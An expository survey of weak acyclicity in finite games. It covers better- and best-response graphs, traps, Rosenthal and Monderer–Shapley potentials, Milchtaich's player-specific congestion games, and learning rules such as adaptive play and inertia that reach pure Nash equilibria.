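# Weak acyclicity and the convergence of better-response dynamics in finite games

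## Improvement moves, equilibria and cycles in finite games

A finite game is weakly acyclic if, whatever strategies the players start with, some sequence of changes, each made by one player to improve their own payoff, ends at a point where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This end point is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, the standard notion of a stable outcome in non-cooperative game theory. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, credit the economist Peyton Young with bringing weak acyclicity into the study of how play changes over time, in a 1993 paper. Economists, computer scientists and control engineers have used it since. For instance, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, had in mind mobile sensors that spread out over an area and network nodes that learn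 by trial which neighbour should carry their traffic.

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This definition does not determine whether players who start elsewhere and consider only their next gain will ever reach an equilibrium.

### Profiles, responses and equilibria

A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite list of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A combination with one strategy for each player is a profile. With two players a table can hold the whole game: one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell is a profile. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. Marden and colleagues give this small example:

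| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the row player switches from U to D while the column player stays at L, the row player's payoff rises from 0 to 1. A change of strategy that raises the mover's payoff, with everyone else's strategy fixed, is a better response. A best response raises that payoff as much as possible. When each player has two strategies, every better response is a best response, since there is only one alternative to switch to. With three or more strategies, a better response may not be a best response, and much of the theory depends on this difference.

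At (D, R), the row player's payoff would fall from 0 to −1 by switching to U, and the column player's would fall from 0 to −1 by switching to L. Neither can gain by switching alone, so (D, R) is a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player picks a single strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their strategies at random, but many games have no pure equilibrium.

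### Two graphs of the same game

The better-response graph of a finite game has a point for each strategy profile. It has an arrow from profile *s* to profile *t* if the two differ in exactly one player's strategy and that player's payoff is strictly higher at *t*. The best-response graph keeps only the arrows along which the player who moves switches to a best response.

In the game above, arrows run from (U, L) to (D, L) and (U, R), and from each of those cells to (D, R). A sequence of profiles that follows the arrows is an improvement path, and a best-response path if every step is a best response. Here both paths from (U, L) end at (D, R) after two moves.

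In both graphs, the profiles with no outgoing arrow are exactly the pure equilibria, since no player can gain there by changing strategy alone. If a player can improve, their best response is also an improvement, so a profile with an outgoing arrow in one graph has one in the other. The graphs therefore have the same equilibria, but the paths to them may differ. Both graphs depend only on how each player ranks their own options, not on the size of the gains or on how one player's payoff compares with another's.

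Four properties follow from the graphs. A game is acyclic if no improvement path returns to its start. Since there are finitely many profiles, every improvement path in such a game must stop, and it can stop only at a pure equilibrium. (Potential games, in which a single number attached to each profile rises with every improvement, are the best-known case.) A game is weakly acyclic if at least one improvement path leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium. Each property has a version under best response, which uses the best-response graph instead. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, puts the four in a line:

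acyclic ⇒ acyclic under best response ⇒ weakly acyclic under best response ⇒ weakly acyclic

The first implication holds because removing arrows cannot create a cycle. The second holds because every path in a finite graph without cycles ends, and the third because a best-response path is also an improvement path. All three converses are false, and examples below will show this for the last two.

Usage varies between papers. Johnston and colleagues use "weakly acyclic" for what this report calls "weakly acyclic under best response." Milchtaich points out that Young's 1993 graph also has arrows between equally good best responses, so a player may move from one to the other without gaining. These extra arrows disappear in a game without ties, where no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies against the same play by the others.

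### Traps

A game is not weakly acyclic if it contains a trap, which is a set of two or more profiles that can all reach one another by improvement moves and that no improvement move leaves. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced the wider concept of a sink equilibrium, which is either a single pure equilibrium or a trap. The paper used best responses, but the concept applies to any graph of moves.

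Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011) state in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has no trap. Their argument uses a construction from Goemans and colleagues.

We merge all profiles that can reach one another into a single point. The merged graph has no cycle, because points on a cycle could all reach one another and would already be merged. It is also finite, so any path extended as far as possible ends at a merged point with no arrow out. If that point contains one profile, the profile has no arrow out and is a pure equilibrium. If it contains two or more, it is a trap. So from every profile, some improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium or into a trap. If the game has no traps, that path leads to an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic.

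Conversely, a game with a trap is not weakly acyclic. Each profile in a trap can reach the others, so it has an outgoing arrow and is not an equilibrium. Since no arrow leaves the trap, an improvement path that starts there never reaches an equilibrium. The same proof, in both directions, works for the best-response graph, so a game is weakly acyclic under best response exactly when that graph has no trap.

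Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, observe that a trap has at least four profiles. A trap contains a cycle, and one player moving alone cannot complete a cycle, because that player's payoff would rise at every step and never return to its first value. So at least two players move, and each must move at least twice to return to their starting strategy.

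### Matching pennies, with and without a way out

The smallest trap is the game of matching pennies, in which each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

At (H, H) the column player gains by switching to T. At (H, T) the row player gains by switching to T. At (T, T) the column player gains by switching back to H, and at (T, H) the row player gains by switching back to H, which returns play to (H, H). All four of the game's profiles lie on this cycle, so the game has no pure equilibrium and is not weakly acyclic.

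A pure equilibrium somewhere in the game does not cure the problem. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this game:

| | L (left) | C (centre) | R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (top)** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M (middle)** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B (bottom)** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The profile (T, L) is a pure equilibrium and an excellent one for both players. The four cells in the lower right corner are matching pennies again, with payoffs of 1 and 2. Play cycles from (M, C) to (M, R), (B, R), (B, C) and back to (M, C). No arrow leaves the corner, because a row player who switched to T, or a column player who switched to L, would drop to 0. Both players would have to change to get from the corner to (T, L), and neither gains by changing first. Yongacoglu and colleagues allow several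 dissatisfied players to move at once, but this makes no difference here because only one player wants to move at each corner profile.

From each of the four remaining cells, play can reach either the equilibrium or the trap, depending on who moves first. At (T, C), for example, the column player can gain 9 by switching to L, which takes play to the equilibrium, where it stops. If the row player moves first, to M or B, play enters the trap and both players receive payoffs of 1 or 2 forever. The game is not weakly acyclic because no improvement path leads out of the trap.

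Now give the corner an exit. Fabrikant and colleagues add a third strategy, X, to matching pennies:

| | X | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **H** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The old cycle is still there, and (X, X) is the only pure equilibrium. At (H, T), the row player gets 0 and can improve by switching to T, which gives 2, or to X, which gives 1. Switching to T continues the cycle. Switching to X leads to (X, T), where the column player can go from 0 to 3 by also switching to X, which brings play to (X, X). Following the cycle from any of its profiles leads to (H, T), and each of the other four non-equilibrium profiles is one improvement away from (X, X). The game is therefore weakly acyclic.

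The game is not weakly acyclic under best response. The only improving move that leaves the cycle is the row player's switch to X at (H, T), and the best response there is T, which gives a larger gain. No best-response path therefore leaves the cycle. Play can escape if the row player sometimes accepts the smaller gain. If the row player chooses T or X with equal probability at (H, T), and each player is equally likely to move at (X, T), then each visit to (H, T) has a one in four chance of leading to the equilibrium, and the chance of still cycling after ten visits is about 6 per cent.

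The size of the exit payoff hardly matters. An earlier game of the same shape, from Marden and colleagues, has an exit payoff of only 0.1, but its graphs behave the same way because 0.1 lies between the mover's current payoff of 0 and the best-response payoff of 1. The result also does not depend on the ties among the zeros in the table. Small changes that break these ties leave the cycle a trap under best response and the exit open under better responses.

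A subgame is the game left after some strategies are deleted. Milchtaich warns that this is unrelated to the subgames of a game tree. In the same table, deleting X for both players leaves matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, so a weakly acyclic game can contain a subgame without one. Every subgame of an acyclic game has a pure equilibrium, because deleting strategies only removes points and arrows from the better-response graph, and a finite graph without cycles always has a point with no arrow out.

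### Why best responses get stuck with two players

The difference between better and best responses is sharpest in two-player games. After a player makes a best response, that player has nothing to gain until the opponent moves, so only the opponent may want to move next. Apt and Simon (2012) use this fact in one of their proofs in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*. If the game has no ties, the opponent also has only one best response, so after the first best response the path of best-response play is fixed and either ends at an equilibrium or enters a cycle. Play cannot leave such a cycle, so a two-player game without ties is weakly acyclic under best response exactly when it is acyclic under best response.

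Ties can reopen the track. Apt and Simon have a game with two rows and three columns that shows how:

| | L (left) | C (centre) | R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (top)** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B (bottom)** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Best responses can run from (T, L) to (B, L), (B, C), (T, C) and back to (T, L). But at (T, C), L and R are both best responses for the column player, and R leads to (T, R), which is a pure equilibrium. The game therefore has a best-response cycle but is still weakly acyclic under best response. This depends on the tie between L and R. If the column player's payoff were slightly higher at (T, L), best-response play could not leave the cycle, and if it were slightly higher at (T, R) instead, the best-response graph would not contain the cycle.

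Best-response and better-response dynamics also differ in games with many strategies. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers all two-player games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. As the number of strategies grows, the share of these games that is weakly acyclic under best response tends to 0. Amiet and colleagues proved that the share weakly acyclic under better response tends to 1.

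One-at-a-time play is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium from every starting point only if the game is weakly acyclic. Any other game has a set of strategy profiles that contains no pure equilibrium and that improvement moves cannot leave. The question is harder with three or more players because several others may want to move after one player's best response. Best-response paths can then branch even in games without ties, so a best-response cycle does not prove that play is stuck, as it would with two players.

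## 1973–1996: From potential games to weakly acyclic games

In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal described a family of games, which he called congestion games, that always have a pure equilibrium. Each player chooses a combination of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. Each resource gives the same payoff to everyone who uses it, and that payoff depends only on the number of users. A player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the chosen resources. For drivers, the payoffs are negative because they measure minutes lost.

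### Rosenthal's potential

Write v(r, k) for what resource *r* pays each user when *k* players use it, and k(r) for the number of players using it at a given profile, its load. Rosenthal attached this number to each profile:

P = the sum, over all resources r, of v(r, 1) + v(r, 2) + … + v(r, k(r))

If the users of a road arrived one at a time and each received the payoff that applied on arrival, P would be the total received. It differs from the sum of the players' actual payoffs because it counts the first user's payoff as if nobody had arrived later.

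When one player changes strategy, P changes by exactly that player's gain or loss. Suppose the player switches from a set of resources *A* to a set *B*. Loads change only on resources that are in one set but not the other. Each resource in *A* but not *B* loses a user, so its sum loses its last term, v(r, k(r)), which is what the player was receiving there. Each resource in *B* but not *A* gains a user, so its sum gains the term v(r, k(r) + 1), which is what the player now receives there. The player's payoff from resources in both sets stays the same, so the change in P equals the player's new total payoff minus the old one.

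Three drivers each choose one of two roads. Road A is short but narrow, and takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes with one, two or three cars on it. Road B is long but wide, and takes 25, 27 or 29 minutes. A driver's payoff is minus the travel time.

| Cars on A, cars on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | P | Total minutes, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 30 | – | −60 | 90 |
| 2, 1 | 20 | 25 | −55 | 65 |
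| 1, 2 | 10 | 27 | −62 | 64 |
| 0, 3 | – | 29 | −81 | 87 |

If all three drivers start on B, the first to switch to A cuts their trip from 29 minutes to 10, and P rises by 19, from −81 to −62. A second driver who switches cuts their trip from 27 minutes to 20, and P rises by 7. With two cars on A and one on B, switching would lengthen the B driver's trip from 25 minutes to 30 and an A driver's from 20 to 27, so no driver switches, and P is at its maximum.

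Since P takes finitely many values and rises with every improvement, every improvement path in a congestion game stops, and it can stop only at a pure equilibrium. The argument also holds for resources that give higher payoffs when more players use them. The equilibrium need not be good for the drivers as a group. Total travel time is lowest, at 64 minutes, with one car on A and two on B, but that profile is not an equilibrium.

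### Monderer and Shapley's three potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extended the idea beyond congestion games in *Potential Games*, which circulated as a manuscript in 1991 and was published in 1996. They asked which games have a function that behaves like Rosenthal's, and distinguished several degrees of similarity. Let *s* and *t* be two profiles that differ only in player *i*'s strategy.

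- P is an exact potential if P(t) − P(s) always equals *i*'s change in payoff.
- P is an ordinal potential if P(t) > P(s) exactly when *i* gains by going from *s* to *t*.
- P is a generalized ordinal potential if P(t) > P(s) whenever *i* gains by going from *s* to *t*. It may also rise when *i* is indifferent.

Rosenthal's P is an exact potential, so every congestion game has one. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game.

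Rescaling one player's payoffs can leave a game without an exact potential. Suppose driver 1 minds each minute twice as much as the others do, so that all of driver 1's payoffs double. All three drivers start on A. Driver 1 moves to B (+10), driver 2 moves to B (−7), driver 1 moves back (+14) and driver 2 moves back (−5). The movers' gains and losses add up to 12, but all three drivers are on A again. An exact potential would have to rise by 12 over these moves and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. The old P is still an ordinal potential, because doubling a player's payoffs does not change which moves raise them.

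Only ties separate the ordinal from the generalized ordinal kind, as in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

The improvement moves run from (T, L) to (B, L), then to (B, R), then to (T, R), where play stops. Assigning these four profiles the values 0, 1, 2, 3 in that order gives a generalized ordinal potential. But the game has no ordinal potential, because the column player is indifferent between L and R against T. An ordinal potential would have to take the same value at (T, L) and (T, R), yet increase with each of the three moves from one to the other. In a game without such ties, every generalized ordinal potential is an ordinal potential.

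Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a generalized ordinal potential if and only if every improvement path ends, a condition they called the finite improvement property. This condition is equivalent to the game being acyclic.

The proof of one direction uses the same argument as for the drivers. If P rises at every step, no profile can repeat, and there are finitely many profiles, so the process must stop.

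For the other direction, suppose that no improvement path returns to its start. A path then visits each profile at most once, so from each profile *s* there is a longest path. Let P(s) be minus its length. If an improvement move leads from *s* to *t*, putting *s* in front of the longest path from *t* gives a path from *s* that is one step longer. So P(s) ≤ P(t) − 1, which means P rises along every improvement move, as required. P is 0 exactly at the equilibria.

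In the three-driver game, this recipe gives 0 with two cars on A, −1 with one or three, and −2 with none. These numbers are cruder than Rosenthal's and harder to compute, since finding them requires knowing every improvement path. Rosenthal's formula needs only the payoffs, so it can be used to prove that the paths end without tracing them. The theorem guarantees that a potential exists whenever every improvement path ends, but it does not provide one that is easy to write down.

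The theorem also turns a question about payoffs into one about a graph whose arrows connect strategy profiles. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) takes such a graph as the basic object and shows that it underlies both potential games and weakly acyclic games. Milchtaich (2026) shows that the same proof works for the best-response graph, and that a variant using the shortest path to an equilibrium yields the weak potentials of weakly acyclic games.

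### When players disagree about the resources

Rosenthal's formula depends on every user of a resource receiving the same payoff. Milchtaich (1996) dropped this condition in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*. In his games each player has a separate payoff function for each resource, so two drivers may value the same road differently. But each player must pick a single resource, and no player's payoff from a resource can go up when more players use it.

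His examples came partly from ecology. In a 1979 experiment, Milinsky fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish split between the ends in proportion to the food supplied at each, so that no fish could eat faster by switching ends. Animals also differ in their food preferences and their fear of predators, and player-specific payoffs allow for these differences.

With only two resources, every improvement path still ends, however many players there are and however much their preferences differ. If a path cycled, resource 2 would be most crowded at some moment just after a player had moved there from resource 1. That player preferred resource 2 at its fullest to resource 1 at its emptiest. At every other moment of the cycle, resource 2 is no fuller and resource 1 is no emptier, so the player never wants to go back, yet must return to complete the cycle. By Monderer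 and Shapley's theorem, these games therefore have a generalized ordinal potential, though in general not an exact one. Milchtaich constructs this potential by counting, for each profile, the profiles from which an improvement path leads there, instead of using the longest path.

The argument fails with three resources, even for two players. Suppose player 1 most prefers being alone on resource 1, then being on resource 2 (alone or shared), then being on resource 3, and least prefers sharing resource 1. Player 2 has the same preferences with resources 1 and 2 swapped. If player 1 starts on resource 3 and player 2 on resource 2, player 1 can move to resource 2, player 2 to resource 3, and player 1 to resource 1. Player 2 can then move to resource 1, player 1 to resource 3, and player 2 to resource 2, which restores the starting profile. Each move benefits the player who makes it.

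This cycle depends on moves that are not best responses. At (2, 2), player 2 moves to resource 3, although resource 1 would be better and would bring play to the equilibrium (2, 1). With two players, every sequence of best-response moves in these games ends. Payoffs cannot rise forever, so at some point one player must join the other on a resource and lower that player's payoff. The player whose payoff fell then leaves for a best response. The player who stays now has the resource alone, and no other resource has become less crowded, so staying is still a best response and neither player can gain by moving.

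### A cycle with three players

With three players and three resources, even best responses can cycle. In Milchtaich's example, each player has a favourite resource, a fallback and one that is useless to them. The favourite and fallback are resources 3 and 2 for player 1, 1 and 3 for player 2, and 2 and 1 for player 3. Milchtaich's payoffs, multiplied by six to clear the fractions, are 4 for having the favourite alone, −2 for sharing it with one other player, 2 for having the fallback alone, −1 for sharing it with one other player, and −60 for the useless resource. Sharing with one other player therefore lowers a player's payoff by 6 on the favourite and by 3 on the fallback.

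| Profile | Move that continues the cycle | Mover's payoff | Other player who could move | Result of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | player 1 to resource 3 | 2 → 4 | player 2 to resource 3 | (2, 3, 1) |
| (3, 1, 1) | player 2 to resource 3 | −2 → −1 | player 3 to resource 2 | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 3, 1) | player 3 to resource 2 | 2 → 4 | player 1 to resource 2 | (2, 3, 1) |
| (3, 3, 2) | player 1 to resource 2 | −2 → −1 | player 2 to resource 1 | (3, 1, 2) |
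| (2, 3, 2) | player 2 to resource 1 | 2 → 4 | player 3 to resource 1 | (2, 3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 2) | player 3 to resource 1 | −2 → −1 | player 1 to resource 3 | (3, 1, 2) |

The sixth move returns play to (2, 1, 1), so the game has no generalized ordinal potential. Ties are not the cause, because the game has none.

The last two columns show how easily the cycle breaks. At each of its six profiles, exactly two players want to move. One player's move continues the cycle, while the other's takes play straight to an equilibrium, either (3, 1, 2), where everyone has their favourite alone, or (2, 3, 1), where everyone has their fallback alone and gets a payoff of 2. If a fair coin decides who moves, the chance that play is still cycling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. With the same coin, play that starts at (2, 1, 1) ends at the worse equilibrium, (2, 3, 1), with probability 2/3.

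Play can therefore leave this cycle, unlike a best-response cycle between two players without ties. Milchtaich showed that in his games with three players and no ties, any infinite sequence of best responses eventually repeats a cycle of six profiles of this form.

### Why an equilibrium is always within reach

Every profile of such a game, with any number of players and resources, has a best-response path to a pure equilibrium. The games are therefore weakly acyclic under best response, although many of them are not acyclic. Milchtaich's proof adds the players one at a time.

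A single player moves to the best resource and stops. Now suppose the result holds for *n* − 1 players, and consider any profile of a game with *n* players. If the last player's choice is held fixed, that player is just a permanent extra user of one resource. The others are then playing a game of the same kind with *n* − 1 players, so some best-response path takes them to an equilibrium among themselves. When the last player is allowed to move again, no one else wants to move.

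The newcomer moves to a best response, giving that resource one more user than before. If a player on the resource with this surplus wants to leave, one such player moves to a best response, which passes the surplus to another resource. This repeats until nobody on the resource with the surplus wants to leave. When a player moves, only the resource they join has a surplus. For the rest of this stage, that resource can't have more users than it had on their arrival, and the other resources can't have fewer, so the player's choice remains a best response. Each player therefore moves at most once, and the stage takes at most *n* moves.

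*The vacancy.* If the surplus has ended up on the resource that the newcomer left, the loads are back to their starting values and play is at an equilibrium. Otherwise that resource is one user short, which leaves a vacancy. A resource is full when it has the load it had at the end of the first stage, counting the vacancy as filled. Nobody wants to join a full resource. Players who moved in the first stage, and players on the resource where the surplus came to rest, are satisfied even with the vacancy open. The other players did not want to switch while the newcomer was still in place, and since then only the resource with the vacancy has become more attractive.

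So a player can gain only by moving to the vacancy. If a player fills it, a new vacancy opens on the resource that player left, and someone else may want to fill that one. The full loads stay the same throughout, so still nobody wants to join a full resource. Each mover leaves a full resource and makes another one full by arriving. The mover's payoff at full load therefore rises with each move, and no player returns to a resource they have left. With *R* resources, each player moves at most *R* − 1 times in this stage. When nobody wants the vacancy any more, the profile is an equilibrium.

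The two stages take at most *n* + *n*(*R* − 1) = *Rn* moves together. Adding this up from one player to *n* bounds the whole path:

L ≤ R · n(n + 1)/2

For ten drivers and five roads, this means that some path of at most 275 moves leads to an equilibrium from any of the 9,765,625 profiles. If the aim is only to find an equilibrium, the players can instead enter an empty game one by one. An entering player leaves no vacancy behind, so only the first stage is necessary, and n(n + 1)/2 steps are enough, or 55 for the ten drivers.

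The bound applies to a well-chosen path. Other paths may be longer or, as the six-profile cycle shows, endless. But a random order of moves reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 if, at every profile, each available best-response move has a chance of at least ε of coming next, regardless of earlier moves. From any profile, the chance of reaching an equilibrium within the next *L* moves is then at least ε^L, so the chance of not having reached one after *m* rounds of *L* moves is at most (1 − ε^L)^m, which tends to 0 as *m* grows. The argument works for any game that is weakly acyclic under best response, but it is nearly useless for estimating speed. With three players, three resources and ε = 1/3, the guaranteed chance per round of 18 moves is about 1 in 387 million, whereas in the example above half of all moves end the cycle.

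### Players of unequal weight

The proof assumes that every player adds the same load to a resource. When one player joins a resource and another leaves, the load therefore returns to what it was before the first player arrived. This fails if the two players add different loads. Milchtaich examined this case by giving each player a weight and letting payoffs depend on the total weight on a resource. A game of this kind with three players and three resources may have no pure equilibrium.

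In his example the weights are 1, 2 and 3. Players 1 and 2 choose between resources 2 and 3, and player 3 between resources 1 and 3. The remaining option pays each of them −10, so they never want it. When the total weight on a resource is *w*, the payoffs are:

- on resource 3, for everyone: 1/w
- on resource 2, for player 1: 1/(15w) + 1/4
- on resource 2, for player 2: 1/w − 3/20
- on resource 1, for player 3: 2/(3w)

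Call each player's lower-numbered option left and resource 3 right. Player 1 always does best on the opposite side from player 3, player 2 on the opposite side from player 1, and player 3 on the opposite side from player 2. Three players in a ring cannot all be opposite to the one before them, because with two sides and an odd number of players some neighbours must match. So somebody always wants to move. Six of the profiles form a cycle:

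| Profile | Mover | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 3) | player 2 to resource 3 | 0.183 → 0.200 |
| (2, 3, 3) | player 3 to resource 1 | 0.200 → 0.222 |
| (2, 3, 1) | player 1 to resource 3 | 0.317 → 0.333 |
| (3, 3, 1) | player 2 to resource 2 | 0.333 → 0.350 |
| (3, 2, 1) | player 3 to resource 3 | 0.222 → 0.250 |
| (3, 2, 3) | player 1 to resource 2 | 0.250 → 0.272 |

Unlike in the cycle in the unweighted game, only one player can improve at each profile in this cycle, and that player has only one improving move. Better-response dynamics that reach any of the six profiles therefore never leave them, whatever the order of moves.

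Weighted games with two resources are acyclic, because the proof above compares only the fullest and emptiest moments and works for total weight as it did for numbers of players. Weighted games in which all players share the same payoff functions are also acyclic. If there were a cycle, one of the changing resources would at some point give the lowest payoff in it. A resource gives its lowest payoff when it is fullest, so some player must have moved to that resource and received that payoff. The resource that player left gave at least as much, so the move was not an improvement. In weighted games with two players, sequences of best responses still always end. Milchtaich relates the two-resource case to a simulation that Cézilly and Boy published in 1991, with two patches of food and six foragers, some of which ate twice as fast as the others. The foragers had to learn the value of each patch,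 and the average distribution over 500 runs quickly settled at the equilibrium.

The restriction to one resource per player matters as much as equal weights. *Complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* deals with players who choose routes through a network and have their own delay functions on each link. Such games may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with two players, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Rosenthal's games have a pure equilibrium even though players can choose any combination of resources, because all players value a resource alike. If players can value resources differently, games with arbitrary combinations of resources can represent every finite game, including those without a pure equilibrium.

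### Young's graph and the name

The name "weakly acyclic" comes from Young's (1993) paper on social customs, *The Evolution of Conventions*, which asked how people with little information could come to share a way of playing a game. In his model, different people play the same game over and over, and each chooses a best reply to an incomplete record of past play. A convention is an equilibrium that continues to be played once everyone remembers nothing else. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, a student essay on Young's model, explains that Young needed a new condition because play can follow a cycle of best replies that never reaches such an equilibrium, even when the game has one. Young gave an example of a two-player game with a twelve-step cycle, then restricted his analysis to games in which a path of best replies leads out of every such cycle.

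Young's graph also has arrows between equally good best replies, so only strict equilibria, where any player who switched alone would do worse, have no arrow out. Milchtaich (2026) calls Young's graph the best-reply graph and notes that the arrows it shares with the better-response graph make up the best-response graph, which contains only improving moves.

A game can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. If every payoff is 0, for example, every profile is a pure equilibrium, so the game is acyclic in the current sense. But in Young's graph every profile has arrows to others, so none is an end point and the game is not weakly acyclic in his sense.

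The opposite case arises in the following three-player game. The third player chooses In or Out, and the first two each choose H, T or X. Under In, the first two play matching pennies with H and T, X gives its user −1, and H and T give 0 against X. Under Out, X gives its user 3, and H and T give 0. The third player receives 1 for choosing Out when both others play X, and 0 otherwise. Under In, the first two players' improving moves cycle through the four profiles of H and T. The third player is indifferent there and has no improving move, so play never leaves those profiles. Young's graph allows the third player to switch to Out despite being indifferent. The first two then each gain by switching to X, and play ends at a strict equilibrium. The game is therefore weakly acyclic in Young's sense but not in the current one.

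In 1996 Milchtaich loosened Young's definition by letting a path end at any pure equilibrium, strict or not. The two definitions agree in games without ties, leaving aside whether better responses count as well as best ones. Fabrikant and colleagues later stated the definition for better responses and coined "weakly acyclic under best response" for the narrower property, which allows only best responses. Some economists call the two properties the weak finite improvement property and the weak finite best-response property, after Monderer and Shapley's term, and Takahashi and Yamamori used "quasi-acyclicity" for the narrower one.

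## 1993–2025: Learning rules that settle in weakly acyclic games

Players who improve in a random order reach an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game, because by chance they eventually follow a path of improvements that ends at one. The learning rules proposed between 1993 and 2025 adapt this idea to players who all move at the same time or who know very little about the game.

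### Why random improvement always arrives

At each step, a uniform random draw picks one of the *n* players. If that player can improve, they switch to one of their better responses, each equally likely. Otherwise they keep their current strategy.

In a weakly acyclic game, take a shortest improvement path from each profile to an equilibrium, and let *L* be the length of the longest of these paths. If no player has more than *k* strategies, the next move on a path has a chance of at least 1/(n(k − 1)) of being the one that happens. From any profile, the chance of reaching an equilibrium within *L* steps is therefore at least

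p = (1/(n(k − 1)))^L

By the same reasoning as for the players who choose among resources,

P(no equilibrium after mL steps) ≤ (1 − p)^m

Play therefore reaches an equilibrium after at most L/p steps on average.

In matching pennies with the extra strategy X, the longest of the shortest paths starts at (T, T) and has five moves. The draw must pick the right player each time, and at (H, T) the row player must also choose X over T, so play follows this path with probability 1/64. The general formula gives only 1/1,024. Even with 1/64, the upper bound on the average is 320 steps, while the true average from (T, T) is 34.

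For this rule, weak acyclicity is also necessary, because players who improve one at a time can never leave a trap.

### Moving at the same time

In many situations nobody arranges for the players to take turns. Suppose two players each choose L or R and want to match:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is acyclic, and from (L, R) any single improvement leads immediately to an equilibrium. But if both players respond at the same time to each other's last move, both switch, and play alternates between (L, R) and (R, L) forever.

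The usual remedy is inertia, a positive probability λ that a player who could improve keeps the old strategy for that period. The cycle ends when exactly one of the two players switches, which happens with probability 2λ(1 − λ) each period. With λ = 1/2, that probability is 1/2, and the chance that the players still mismatch after ten periods is 1 in 1,024. With λ = 0.9, that chance is about 14 per cent, because both players usually keep their strategies.

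This kind of cycle is common in larger games too. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that when both players in a two-player potential game with random payoffs best-respond simultaneously and without inertia, play quickly falls into a cycle of length two if there are enough strategies. In their simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly.

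Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, state the rule with inertia for any number of players. Players who are already playing a best response keep their strategy. Each of the others keeps their old strategy with probability λ and otherwise picks one of their best responses at random. The proof above carries over because there is a probability of at least λ^(n−1)(1 − λ)/k that the next move on a given path happens while everyone else stays put. Play therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that is weakly acyclic under best response. Johnston and colleagues trace this result to Young (2004) and note that it also holds for better responses, in which case it covers all weakly acyclic games.

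### What the players know

A player who best-responds must know their own payoffs and see what the others do. Rules that need no more than this are uncoupled, meaning that no player's behaviour depends on anyone else's payoffs. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) distinguishes a narrower class, called completely uncoupled or payoff-based, in which players know only the strategies they have used and the payoffs they received each time. Weak acyclicity matters for both classes because no uncoupled rule that looks back only one period and does not change over time reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

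The guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is almost sure convergence of play, which means that with probability 1 the players eventually reach an equilibrium and play it forever after. A weaker guarantee is that play is at an equilibrium with high probability in every sufficiently late period, though players may occasionally leave it. Some results concern only the long-run share of time that play spends at equilibria.

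| Rule | What a player uses | Guarantee in weakly acyclic games |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive play (1993) | own payoffs and a random sample of past play | almost sure convergence, if samples are small enough |
| Better replies with sampling (2001) | the payoffs of the current strategy and of one that the player tries out | almost sure convergence |
| Regret with inertia (2007) | own payoffs and the others' past strategies | almost sure convergence in games without ties |
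| Simple experimentation (2009) | own past strategies and payoffs | equilibrium with probability at least p in every late period, for any chosen p < 1 |
| Decentralized Q-learning (2017) | the state, own decisions and own costs | almost sure convergence of the players' policies, if learning phases are long enough |
| Aspiration-based learning (2025) | own past strategies and noisy payoffs | long-run play concentrates on equilibria as the rule's parameters shrink, under extra conditions |

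### Learning from what others did

In adaptive play, Young's 1993 model, players choose best replies to an incomplete record of past play. Random sampling has the same effect as inertia, since two players who look at different records may react differently. In the matching game above, suppose the last two periods were (L, R) and (R, L), and each player looks at one of them at random and matches what the other did in it. With probability 1/4 both choose L. The next row player then sees only L in the column player's last two choices and plays L. The next column player sees one R and one L, and plays L with probability 1/2. If so, the last two periods are both (L, L), and neither player has a reason to switch. The same can happen with R, so the players settle within two periods with probability 1/4. If they remembered only the last period, they would alternate forever.

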